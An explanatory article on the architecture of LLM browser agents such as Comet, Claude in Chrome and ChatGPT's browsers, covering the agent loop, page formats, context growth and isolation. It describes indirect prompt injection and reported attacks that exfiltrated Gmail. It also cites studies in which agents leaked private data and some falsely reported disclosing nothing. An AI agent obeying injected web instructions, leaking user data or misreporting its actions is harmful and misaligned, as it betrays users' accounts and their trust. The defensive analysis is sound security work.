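# How LLM browser agents are built, and where untrusted web content enters them

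## The three parts of a browser agent

A browser agent is a system in which a large language model operates a web browser to carry out a user's task. The user describes the result they want in ordinary language. The system then opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and fills in forms until it has finished or needs help. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer browser agents to the public. For example, Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, had Chrome's agent fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter, according to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

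Suppose someone asks an agent to look up a laptop model at each of two online shops, then write the prices and specifications side by side in a web document. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on securing browser agents, uses nearly the same example of an ordinary task that spans several websites. The task involves three pieces of software. The person types the request into the user client, which might be a chat panel at the side of the window. The shops and the document open in the browsing environment, which is a browser together with the code that lets a program control it. The agent service connects the two. It keeps track of the task, gets the next step from the language model and sends it to the browsing environment as a command.

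Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) set out this three-part description in *BrowseSafe* before proposing a defence for such agents. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes one such agent. The description divides the system by function, so the three parts may run on one computer or on separate ones.

### What each part holds and passes on

The user client, the smallest of the three parts, displays the conversation and lets the user stop the task or approve a step. It sends the user's request to the agent service, sometimes with the date and time or a few facts about the page already open. The service returns a final report when the task ends. During the task, the agent can also address a command to the user, for instance to ask whether it should go ahead.

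The agent service holds the state of the task because a language model on its own only takes in text (and, in many current systems, images) and produces more text. It can't open a page, and it has no record of the first shop when it gets to the second unless the service supplies that information again. Everything the model receives when it chooses its next step is its context. Midway through the laptop errand, the context would contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the commands issued so far and whatever the first shop's page returned.

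The model uses that context to produce either an answer for the user or a tool call, a structured command such as "navigate", "read the page" or "fill this form", with the details included. The service forwards the tool call to the browsing environment, which executes it and sends back a result, called the observation. The service then adds the observation to the context and calls the model again. This repeated cycle is called the agent loop. Zhang and colleagues note that a complex task may take dozens or even hundreds of tool calls. Some agents also start a subagent, a second agent with its own model calls and context, to do part of the work.

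The browsing environment holds the tabs, the cookies and the automation code. Chrome makes extensions request each capability separately, so the permissions of Anthropic's Chrome extension show what its automation code can do. According to *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the "scripting" permission lets the agent read the text of web pages, and the "debugger" permission lets it click buttons, type and take screenshots. Other permissions let it open and switch tabs, download files and put its tabs in a coloured group so that users can tell them from their own.

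The agent service sends the model's commands to the browser and receives page content in return, which anyone on the web may have written.

### Pages, frames and logins

A web page arrives as HTML, which is text with markup. The browser turns it into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree whose elements are the page's headings, paragraphs, buttons and form fields. Scripts on the page can keep changing the tree after the page has loaded.

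Agents commonly give the model a substitute for the DOM, such as a screenshot or the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a simplified text outline of the page's elements, of the kind that blind people's screen readers use. Playwright, a browser automation framework from Microsoft, can produce such an outline for an agent. A button named "Submit" appears on one line, which ends in a reference such as e12, and the model presses the button by issuing a click command that names e12.

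Zverev and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented shop page. Its outline has a heading with a product and its price, which the shop wrote; a line with the latest customer review, which a stranger wrote; and a line with the last digits of the user's saved payment card, which are private. An ordinary agent's model receives these as adjacent lines in the same format, with no label showing who wrote each one or whether it is private.

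A page can also contain an embedded frame ("iframe"), a second page displayed inside the first. Advertisements often arrive this way. The shop decides where the frame goes, but the advertiser's server supplies its content.

Websites keep users logged in with cookies, which are small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with later requests to that site. After someone signs in, the site uses a cookie to recognise that person's requests as coming from the same account, for a period called a login session. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a secure form, and the model never receives it. The agent then works in the signed-in session, which lasts into later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. The agent can therefore do a great deal in the account without the password.

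Browsers keep sites apart by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two shops on different hosts have different origins, and so do the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a single shop. The browser's same-origin policy stops content from one origin from reading or changing content from another. A script on the first shop's page can't read the user's web document in the next tab, and an advertisement in a frame can't read the shop page around it.

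The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages. It doesn't stop a user from copying a price from a shop and pasting it into a document, and a browser agent acts from the user's position. Zverev and colleagues point out that the policy doesn't govern these data flows, although many useful tasks, including the laptop errand, consist almost entirely of them.

### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is anything that someone other than the user and the agent's developer wrote or could alter. This includes customer reviews, advertisements, and emails in the user's own inbox that someone else sent.

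In prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Many authors call this form indirect prompt injection, since the attacker never types anything into the user client. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a long forum discussion. An attacker puts an instruction to the agent deep in one of the comment threads, the text enters the context, and the model may follow it instead of the user's request. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users that malicious instructions may be invisible to a person looking at the page but available to the agent. Google's examples of what these instructions might cause include posting private details from the user's email on a public website.

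An attacker can also use data injection, which means placing false data where the agent will rely on it, without giving any instructions. For example, a review or listing could state a false battery life, which the agent would copy into the comparison. Data injection is harder to rule out than injected instructions, because an agent that compares laptops has to rely on something it reads.

### How browser agents differ from chatbots and scripts

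A chatbot with web search also puts web text into a model's context, and prompt injection can affect it too. But it mostly can't act on websites. ChatGPT's extension for Chrome now includes both kinds of system. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that in Chat mode, ChatGPT can gather information from across the user's open tabs. In Work mode, it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files in those tabs, where the user is typically already signed in. One of OpenAI's sample requests is to compare three couches by dimensions, material, delivery time and return policy. Chat mode could probably do that, but putting the comparison into a spreadsheet on another site takes an agent.

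Programmers have long used frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright to drive browsers with scripts that set out the sequence of steps in advance, such as opening a page, finding a field and entering a value. Such a script tends to break if the shop redesigns its page. A hostile sentence in a review doesn't affect it, because no part of the script interprets sentences as guidance about what to do next. A browser agent may use the same framework to click and type, but a model picks each step after reading the last page. This lets the agent cope with a redesigned shop, and it also means that a hostile review can influence what the agent does.

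### Products in December 2026

Google builds its agent into Chrome. *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* describes a side panel that draws on the user's open tabs. A feature called auto browse carries out multi-step tasks. The user checks a plan before the task starts, and Google says the agent aims to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending messages or submitting forms. Google first offered auto browse to subscribers to its two most expensive AI plans. McNeal reports that Google announced on December 3, 2026, that it was extending the feature to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India.

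ChatGPT includes browsing agents that can work in three browsers. The cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user's own machine is off. Another browser is built into the ChatGPT desktop app. The agent can also use the user's regular Chrome, including sites where they are already signed in, as OpenAI explains in *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI's earlier product, a separate browser named Atlas, appears in much of the research literature, including *BrowseSafe*, but is no longer available. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas's last day would be August 9, 2026, and has since confirmed the closure in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

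Anthropic offers the Claude in Chrome extension to paying subscribers. Anthropic's desktop app also includes a browser, which the company says has the same browsing capabilities as the extension. Anthropic tells users that Claude in Chrome is "still risky" even with its safety classifiers.

Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser with the agent built in. AI Agent Index's *Comet*, a profile in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, describes a sidebar with a chat box and a running record of the agent's actions, and a browser window that is tinted while the agent works. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Perplexity began charging for Comet's browser control through its "Computer credits" in September 2026, which annoyed existing subscribers. In October, the company adapted the iPhone version to a folding phone (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity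 updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). Smaller firms also compete; Zverev and colleagues name Skyvern alongside Comet and auto browse.

### The disputed line

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users to "treat website content as untrusted." Hardly anyone who works on these systems would object to that as a rule of thumb, but it leaves much of the design open, because an agent has to use some website content even to compare two laptops. People disagree about where in the system designers should draw the line between trusted and untrusted.

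Zhang and colleagues place the trust boundary around the agent. They trust the browser agent, treat everything from the web as untrusted, and check for attacks when a tool returns its result, before the model receives it. Other designs place boundaries between websites. SOPGuard, one of the systems Zverev and colleagues test against their own, applies the same-origin policy to agents and asks the user to approve data flows from one origin to another. ceLLMate, an earlier defence that they discuss but do not test, blocks web requests that fall outside a policy chosen for the task.

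Zverev and colleagues propose separating trusted from untrusted content within a page. They trust the user, the browser, the model and its provider, and the operators of websites on a list that the user keeps. Those operators label each element of their pages, marking a shop's price as trusted, for example, and the review beneath it as untrusted. The system withholds the untrusted parts from the model that acts. If those parts need interpreting, the system passes them to a quarantined model, which can read untrusted content but can't call tools.

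On the invented shop page, a cleverly written review could trigger a purchase if the agent trusts everything from the shop's origin. Zverev and colleagues argue that an agent that distrusts everything from that origin must stop for approval before every step with real consequences, so it would save the user little effort. Their labels would avoid both problems, but only on sites whose operators add them.

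## The agent loop, step by step

The agent service runs the loop as ordinary program code, and the core of it is short. Without error handling, it comes to about a dozen lines:

```
history = []
repeat:
    context = instructions + request + history
    reply = model(context)
    if reply is a final answer:
        show it to the user and stop
    for each call in reply:
        if the call goes to the user:
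            result = ask_user(call)
        else:
            result = run_in_browser(call)
        add call and result to history
```

Only the fourth line involves a language model. The rest is conventional code that follows the same rules on every pass. In the laptop errand, the history is empty on the first pass, so the model receives only the developer's instructions, which list the available tools, and the user's request. It replies with a call to open the first shop. The service runs the call in the browser and stores the call and the page that comes back. On the second pass, the model receives the same instructions and request, followed by its first call and the shop's page. It might then reply with a call to open the laptop's specifications.

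The same loop in symbols:

```
a(t) = M(s, u, h(t−1))
o(t) = E(a(t))
h(t) = h(t−1) followed by a(t) and o(t)
```

Here s stands for the developer's instructions and u for the user's request. At step t, the model M chooses the action a(t), the environment E returns the observation o(t), and both are added to the history h. E is usually the browser and the website open in it. Its output depends on the website's current state, so the same click can return a different page an hour later, after a price change or a new review.

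*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, uses nearly the same formula. It gives newly retrieved outside content its own symbol, because in an indirect attack that content is the only input the attacker can alter. In a browser agent, the outside content is mostly the observations. The formula lists s, u and h as separate inputs, but the model receives them as one sequence of text with markers between the parts.

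### From the model's reply to a click

The agent's software has to turn the text of the model's reply into an action. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, describe this cycle in BrowserGym, an open-source framework for building web agents, before attacking it. BrowserGym opens a starting page, extracts the accessibility tree and builds a prompt from an explanation of the setting, the user's goal, the tree and a list of permitted actions. The model replies, often with some reasoning followed by a command such as click('142'), where 142 is an element's number in the tree. BrowserGym picks the command out of the reply, converts it to a Python function call and runs it. The next pass starts from the changed page.

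BrowserGym checks little beyond the reply's syntax. If the reply contains a well-formed command to click element 142, BrowserGym performs the click. The parser also tolerates small errors. The model that Johnson and colleagues tested sometimes wrote double quotation marks instead of single ones, and its commands still ran.

Playwright comes with a server that offers its commands to a model as tools. According to Zverev and colleagues, the tools for clicking and typing return an updated snapshot of the page. An agent therefore receives page content even when the model only clicks a button.

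References can go out of date when a page redraws itself between the snapshot and the click. The number that belonged to a "Cancel" button may by then belong to "Delete". *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which reports on a year of running a commercial browser agent, covers this problem. Its system attaches a version number to each reference and rejects a click if the version is no longer current. The model then gets an error message and a fresh snapshot as its observation. Its standing instructions are never to retry the same action twice.

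A single reply can also contain several tool calls. Vardanyan had an agent fill in a 28-field form, first one field at a time and then in batches. Batching cut the tool calls from 38 to 10 and the time from 245 seconds to 105. However, the model doesn't see the page between the actions in a batch. That rarely matters in a plain form, but it would on a site where each choice changes the next screen.

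### How a step ends

Each pass ends with the model either giving a final answer or making more tool calls. The model therefore judges whether the task is complete, and the basic loop has no separate check. If the model misreads a confirmation page, it can report a purchase that never went through, and the service will pass that report to the user.

When a tool call goes to the user, for instance to ask which of two laptop configurations they meant, the loop waits for the reply and adds it to the history, just as it would add a page.

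A product can also require approval for whole classes of action. Holguin (2025), in *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls*, describes an update that made Comet get the user's explicit approval before clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data. The choice then applies for the rest of the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), however, contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which stops for approval before sensitive operations, with Comet, which proceeds on its own once a task has started. Both accounts can be right if an early approval covers most of the steps that follow.

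In the pseudocode above, the model decides when to ask for approval, so a model misled by a web page may not ask. In SPIDES, built by Zverev and colleagues, ordinary code compares each action with a policy and stops for approval if the action violates that policy, regardless of the model's judgment.

Users can also send messages without being asked. Perplexity's agent product, Computer, accepts them while it is working. These messages used to reach the agent right away, but Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's announcements, records a setting from November 2026 that holds them until the current turn ends. When a message arrives mid-task, the request u in the formula is no longer fixed.

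### One request through Comet

Companies seldom publish the messages that pass between the parts of their agents. In Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, however, the security researcher Raul Klugman-Onitza reconstructed Comet's message flow from the code of the browser's extensions and its traffic with Perplexity's servers. The example request is to go to Hacker News, a technology news site, and click the top link.

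The user types the request into the Sidecar, a panel on the right of the browser window. The panel is a web page from Perplexity's site. It sends the request to Perplexity's backend, where the agent service and the model run. The backend then opens a stream of server-sent events, a standard way for a server to keep sending text to a page over one connection. The model's reasoning and replies arrive on this stream piece by piece, and the panel displays them as a chat.

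When the model needs to operate the browser, the stream delivers a different kind of message, which Perplexity calls an "entropy_request". It contains the task details and the address for a second connection. The Sidecar unpacks the message and passes it to comet-agent, one of three Chrome extensions that come with Comet. The extension then opens the second connection directly to the backend. This connection is a WebSocket, which carries messages in both directions, so the backend can send commands while the extension returns page content, screenshots and results.

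Zenity Labs found these commands on the second connection:

| Command | What the extension does |
|---|---|
| Navigate | Goes to an address, or back and forward |
| ReadPage | Returns the page's accessibility tree |
| GetPageText | Returns the page converted to formatted text |
| FormInput | Sets the value of a form field, which the model names by reference |
| ComputerBatch | Performs a series of clicks, drags, scrolls and keystrokes at screen coordinates |
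| TabsCreate | Opens new tabs |
| CreateSubagent | Starts a nested automation task |

For the Hacker News request, the backend would begin with Navigate. Before opening the address, the extension checks it against fixed rules that block the browser's own settings and password pages, files on the user's computer, and any site that Perplexity or the user has blocked. ReadPage would come next. The extension gets the full accessibility tree through Chrome's debugging interface and returns it as indented text, with a reference for each link, button and text box. If the top story's link is ref_32, the model can click ref_32, and the extension finds that element on the page and clicks it. The model can give screen coordinates instead.

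The result returns over the WebSocket, and the model uses it to write the final answer. The user receives this answer on the original chat stream, which stays open until the answer is complete.

The division between the two connections isn't strict. Zenity Labs also found a few simpler commands in the chat stream, including ones to open a tab, close tabs and fetch the content of a single URL. A request that needs only one of these may never use the WebSocket.

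Zenity Labs published the reconstruction on February 11, 2026, and Comet may have changed since then. Its extensions update automatically from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity can rename a command or reroute a message without users noticing.

The most recent outside description is in a complaint that two Comet users filed in California on November 27, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026). According to the complaint, Comet has a bundle of extensions that Perplexity updates without user action. One watches the active tab, and another, the "Sidecar Extension", allegedly sends the address of each page to Perplexity before the user has opened the assistant. The plaintiffs suggest that it does this to prepare suggested prompts for the panel. No court has tested these claims, Perplexity hasn't yet answered them, and the plaintiffs don't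 state which version of Comet they are describing.

The complaint supports the general arrangement of a side panel, self-updating extensions and a remote backend. It doesn't cover the WebSocket or the individual commands. The overall design in Zenity Labs' account is therefore probably still accurate, but the names and the exact order of messages are reliable only for February 2026.

### One page in three formats

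Comet's ReadPage and GetPageText return the same page in different forms, and the model can also work from a screenshot. The format determines what information the model gets about the page.

This sketch stands in for a screenshot of an invented shop page for a laptop, showing only the part that fits in the window. The hyphens around the first price mean the shop has crossed it out.

```
+-----------------------------------------------+
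|  Aster 14 laptop                         [♡]  |
|  +---------------+                            |
|  |    (photo)    |     -£999-   £849          |
|  |  REFURBISHED  |                            |
|  +---------------+     [ Add to basket ]      |
+-----------------------------------------------+
```

The accessibility tree of the page, in a format like Playwright's, might be:

```
- heading "Aster 14 laptop" [ref=e1]
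- button [ref=e2]
- img [ref=e3]
- text: £999 £849
- button "Add to basket" [ref=e4]
- paragraph: Battery lasts all day. (Sam)
- link "Full specifications" [ref=e5]
```

And the page text might be:

```
Aster 14 laptop
£999 £849
Add to basket
Battery lasts all day. (Sam)
Full specifications
```

The screenshot doesn't show the review or the link to the specifications, because the agent would have to scroll down to see them. It also has no references, so the model must estimate the coordinates of each click.

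The accessibility tree covers the whole page and gives the model a reliable way to refer to each control. But it lacks the word "refurbished", which appears only in the photo, and a comparison of laptop prices would be misleading without it. The tree also doesn't show that one price is crossed out, because the shop did that with a styling rule. The heart-shaped button appears without a name because the shop never labeled it.

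The page text has the same gaps and also drops the structure. "Add to basket" looks like any other phrase, and the heart button is missing. This format works for reading a long article but not for operating a page. Text in the same colour as its background would normally appear in both text formats, but a person looking at the screenshot would miss it.

Raw HTML would preserve more, but it is much longer. In Vardanyan's example, a single form field for a weight in kilograms took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. The savings depend on how well developers label their pages, and many don't do it well. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders. Trees can also fail to show that a dialog box covers part of the page, so the agent may try to click something underneath it.

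Agents that work from screenshots have trouble with small, crowded targets. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas on a calendar widget with cells 24 pixels wide. Atlas often failed to pick the right day, sometimes after several minutes. Vardanyan inferred from this behaviour that Atlas worked from screenshots, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, so the weakness may be smaller now.

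Developers have tried to give screenshots something like references. One method draws a numbered box around each clickable element, so that the model can answer "click 5". On a calendar, the boxes overlap so much that the screenshot becomes unreadable. Vardanyan also tried laying a chessboard-like grid over the page, but abandoned it for much the same reason.

In Vardanyan's experience, combining the accessibility tree with screenshots works better. The agent gets the tree after every action and requests a screenshot only when the tree isn't enough, for example with a chart. Google Sheets and the design program Figma also require screenshots, because they draw much of their content as pixels and expose few separate elements to the tree. With this mixture and its other tools, the agent completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of browser tasks on which people averaged 95.7%.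 *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents, likewise lists text, images and combinations of the two as the formats in use.

### How observations fill the context

Models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that the developer's instructions for the laptop errand take up 4,000 tokens and the user's request takes 50. Each tool call adds 100 tokens and each observation adds 5,000, roughly what a moderately busy page might need. If the service keeps everything, the context grows like this:

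| When the model chooses | Tokens in the context | Share that came from observations |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4,050 | 0% |
| Step 10 | 49,950 | 90% |
| Step 20 | 100,950 | 94% |
| Step 40 | 202,950 | 96% |

By step 40, the user's own words make up about one token in 4,000. Because the service resends the history on every pass, the model processes about 4.1 million tokens over the 40 steps, 20 times as many as the final context contains.

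The invented figures are not extreme. Vardanyan uses a figure of 10,000 tokens per snapshot, which would bring the context past 200,000 tokens after 20 actions. Longer contexts cost more, take longer to process, and make mistakes more likely because the model can miss relevant details among old pages. According to Vardanyan, the standard Playwright server and a similar one for Chrome's developer tools caused this growth in late 2025, because every intermediate snapshot stayed in the conversation.

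### Shortening the history

The simplest remedy is to discard old pages. A snapshot of the first shop from 30 steps ago is mostly useless for clicking because its references no longer work. If the service in the example keeps all the tool calls but only the latest observation, the context at step 40 falls from 202,950 tokens to 12,950. Vardanyan measured a similar effect in a real agent. Its context passed 43,000 tokens after 15 actions with the full history, but levelled off at around 12,600 with a shortened one.

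But by the time the agent on the laptop errand opens the document to write its comparison, the service has discarded both shops' pages. Vardanyan's agent therefore writes a short note, such as an order number or a price, with each tool call, and the service keeps these notes after the page is gone. The idea came from Browser Use, an open-source agent framework. The service keeps the last 40 to 50 steps in detail and summarises or drops older ones.

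In terms of the formula, the model now chooses its action from a condensed history:

```
a(t) = M(s, u, c(h(t−1)))
```

The function c stands for whatever the service does to shorten the history. If the model doesn't note the first shop's battery figure, the agent has to go back for it or continue without it. If the model notes a false figure from a review, that figure stays in the context after the review is gone.

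A service can also trim the current page before the main model receives it. Vardanyan used a small, cheap model to select the parts of each snapshot that seemed relevant to the task. It was instructed to keep all forms and buttons but cut a long list of products to the first five. This shrank a typical snapshot from 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000. The main model sometimes had to request the missing parts, so tool calls rose by 34%, but the total cost still fell by 57%. This rule can hide the right answer in a shopping task, since the cheapest laptop might be sixth on the list. The service marks each cut, and the main model has to decide whether to request the missing content.

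Other services wait until the conversation is long and then summarise it all at once, which users may notice as a pause. In November 2026, Perplexity moved this work into the background for new long-running conversations in Computer. The company said the change cut the pauses by 94% and the credits used per turn by 7%.

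## Which machine runs each part, and whose logins the agent uses

The user client, the browsing environment and the agent service can run on one computer or several, and the language model may run on yet another. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight agents, some with a browser on the user's device and others with one on a remote server. The browser's location doesn't determine which accounts the agent can use, because a remote browser can hold the user's logins and a browser on the user's laptop can start with an empty profile (the store of cookies, history and passwords that a browser keeps for one user).

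| Product | Where the browser runs | Logins the agent can use | Who receives page content | Where the main limits sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | User's device | The user's own | Perplexity | Browser extension |
| Claude in Chrome | User's device | The user's own | Anthropic | Chrome's permissions, Anthropic's software |
| Gemini in Chrome | User's device | The user's own | Google | The browser itself |
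| ChatGPT Atlas (closed) | User's device | The user's own, or none | OpenAI | The browser itself |
| Browser Use, run locally | User's device | Only those in its own profile | The chosen model provider | Left to whoever runs it |
| OpenAI's cloud browser | OpenAI's remote computer | Only those the user creates there | OpenAI | OpenAI's service |

### Agents in the user's own browser

Ukani and colleagues note that Perplexity intends Comet to replace the user's default browser. People who use it that way sign in to their email, bank and shops in Comet, and the agent works with the same cookies. The loop and the model run on Perplexity's servers, which send commands to an extension on the user's machine. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the same division, with profiles,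 cookies and browsing data on the user's machine and chat and agent sessions on Perplexity's servers. The cookie for an email account therefore stays on the user's machine, but when the agent reads the inbox, the text of the messages goes to Perplexity.

Comet's checks on blocked addresses run in the extension, so a model misled by a web page can't bypass them. But the checks can't distinguish a harmless click on a permitted site from a harmful one.

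Claude in Chrome adds an agent to the user's existing browser. Vardanyan describes it as bringing automation into existing sessions, so the agent has the logins of the Chrome profile where it is installed. The text and screenshots it collects go to the Claude model on Anthropic's servers. The agent's loop could run in the extension or on a server, since the extension would need much the same Chrome permissions either way. Chrome enforces those permissions, but they are coarse. An extension that can click a link can also click "Buy", so any finer limit has to come from Anthropic's software or from the model.

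OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to a similar extension for its Codex agent, describes finer limits. Codex asks before working on each new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. It also asks each time before using the browsing history. The user can turn off the site prompts with a single setting, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk. According to the guide, OpenAI doesn't keep a complete record of what the agent does in Chrome, but it does store the page text, screenshots and tool calls that enter the agent's context.

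Google's auto browse is built into Chrome. The agent uses the user's open tabs and logins, and the page content it needs goes to Google's models. Because Google writes both the agent and the browser, it can build limits into the browser's code, including which sites the agent may read or act on.

OpenAI had the same control over Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, where it did not use their existing cookies and needed approval to sign in anywhere.

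When OpenAI closed Atlas, it moved the browser's agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). The agent can download files in the desktop app's browser, which it could not do in Atlas.

### Agents with a browser of their own

Browser Use is a program that launches and controls a browser, either on the user's machine or in the company's cloud. Ukani and colleagues found in its source code that the local version opens the user's installed Chrome, if there is one, but with a separate profile that doesn't load the user's history or passwords. The window may look like the user's normal Chrome, but the agent isn't logged in to the user's shopping or email accounts. If Chrome is missing, the program tries a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built.

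A local copy of Browser Use sends page content to the model provider its operator chooses. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) reported that, at the time, the program put the page's HTML at the end of the prompt and that its standing instructions didn't warn the model about commands hidden in that HTML. Operators therefore had to set many of the limits on the agent themselves.

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a remote browser. OpenAI ran the model, the loop and the browser, so web pages never had to load on the user's device. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, users took control of the browser to type a password or card number, and Operator took no screenshots while they did.

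Operator's model was trained to ask the user before submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline banking transactions. OpenAI's system card lists other limits that did not depend on the model's judgment: a monitor that read the current screenshot and paused the task if it detected something suspicious, and a requirement that the user keep watching on high-risk sites such as email.

ChatGPT Agent succeeded Operator in July 2025, and OpenAI's cloud browser now does the same kind of work. OpenAI says the cloud browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the tabs, passwords or logins on the user's device. Users can have it ask before visiting each new site, let ChatGPT judge the address, or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against the last option. When a site requires a login, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing before the user sees the form.

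Websites can also decide whether to let an agent in. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically so that a site can verify they come from ChatGPT. Identifying an agent is harder when it runs in the user's own browser. Zenity Labs considers Comet's actions indistinguishable from a person's because they go through Chrome's debugging interface.

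### Two accounts of where the loop runs

Zhang and colleagues define the agent service as the host of the agent and its state. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) instead places the loop and the conversation history on the client side, with only the model running on someone else's servers.

The two accounts fit different products. *BrowseSafe* came partly from Perplexity, whose servers run Comet's loop. Trail of Bits was generalising from several browsers it chose not to name. Its description suits a program such as a local copy of Browser Use, which runs the loop itself and calls another company's model. In its audit of Comet, Trail of Bits also placed the agent sessions on Perplexity's servers, so it agrees with *BrowseSafe* about that product.

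Running the loop locally protects privacy less than it might seem to, because the loop still sends the context to the model on every pass. The page text therefore leaves the device unless the model also runs there.

Where the loop runs matters more for control. A company that hosts the loop can check each page before the model receives it, and can change that check for all its users at once. With a local loop, the check has to run on the user's device or in another remote call, but the user can inspect and change the loop.

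### The case for the user's own browser

Many tasks require a login. In the laptop errand, the two shops are public, but the document for the comparison is in the user's account. OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for sites such as LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail, and for companies' internal tools. Rijo's sample requests include filling in a form for a new dentist and adding the appointment to the user's work and personal calendars. An agent in the user's browser can start on this request immediately, because the user has already signed in and passed any two-factor checks.

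OpenAI said in July 2026 that the first version of its cloud browser worked only on public pages. The agent could look for flights or check whether a restaurant had a table, but it couldn't sign in or pay, and a task stopped if it reached a login page. OpenAI added sign-in on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI had probably planned this change, since it said in July that the restriction applied "at launch".

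The user's own browser also has some security advantages. Its login sessions stay on the user's device, whereas the cloud browser's sessions are kept on a computer at OpenAI, according to Notebookcheck. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An extension in ordinary Chrome avoids that delay because Google updates the browser. A user at the computer can also watch the agent's tabs and stop it.

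### The case for a separate browser

An attacker who influences a logged-in agent can use the user's accounts without stealing a password. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) gives one example in which a user asks for a summary of a work page. Text an attacker added to the page directs the agent to a second site, where the agent approves access to a service the user never mentioned. If the agent weren't logged in there, it would normally reach a sign-in form instead of the approval screen.

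In April 2025, Trail of Bits built several attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's security lead said the company closed these gaps before launch. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to Atlas users that attackers might "take actions as you on logged in sites."

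Vardanyan's commercial agent had full access to users' logged-in sessions. Vardanyan nevertheless argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable when an agent can reach someone's bank, email and employer's systems. The risk adds up quickly. If each hostile page had an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that read 100 of them would have a 63% chance of falling for at least one:

```
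1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

An agent can also reveal private information without injected instructions. In *AgentTell* (2026), researchers gave agents private information on one website and watched what they did on another. The agents' choices revealed the information in 61.1% of sessions, even though the user had told them not to disclose it. For instance, an agent that had read the user's affiliation usually took the matching route through the second site. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent falsely told the user in its final report that it had disclosed nothing personal.

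*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a form asks for information the user hasn't provided. For example, a person returning a product might supply the item's name, the date and the reason. If the form asks for more, the agent can search the order history in the user's account, and may then submit other private details it found while searching. Across three agent frameworks and six models, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. Instructing the agents to use only permitted sources cut their success rate to 30%, and most of the tasks they completed still involved a disclosure.

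The private material in *GapLeak* included files and calendars as well as website accounts, so the 37% doesn't measure the risk from logins alone. The figure does support the general point that agents tend to use whatever they can reach. Removing access is more reliable than asking them not to use it.

### Isolation and what it costs

Trail of Bits recommends that an agent's browsing tools not sign in as the user or have access to the user's data. The tools should run in a separate browser instance or a minimal, sandboxed browser engine, where they can't use the user's cookies, history or stored site data.

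An isolated browser would have stopped several of the firm's own attacks, because it has no private sessions to read and nothing it does changes the user's own browser. In one attack, a malicious page got the agent to fetch private data from another site where the user was logged in. In another, the agent silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. A third filled the user's browsing history with sites they never chose to visit.

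An agent running in a separate browser is still vulnerable to prompt injection. A hostile page can make it give a false answer, or make it send part of the conversation to an attacker by opening a URL that contains the text. That text can include anything confidential the user has typed into the chat panel.

Trail of Bits also concedes that isolation is restrictive, because the agent can't use services where the user is already signed in. This removes much of the convenience that makes these products attractive. The firm suggests asking users to sign in again inside the isolated browser when a task requires it, and accepts that this adds friction. It presents isolation as a short-term measure while developers work on rules that would let agents use logged-in sites more safely.

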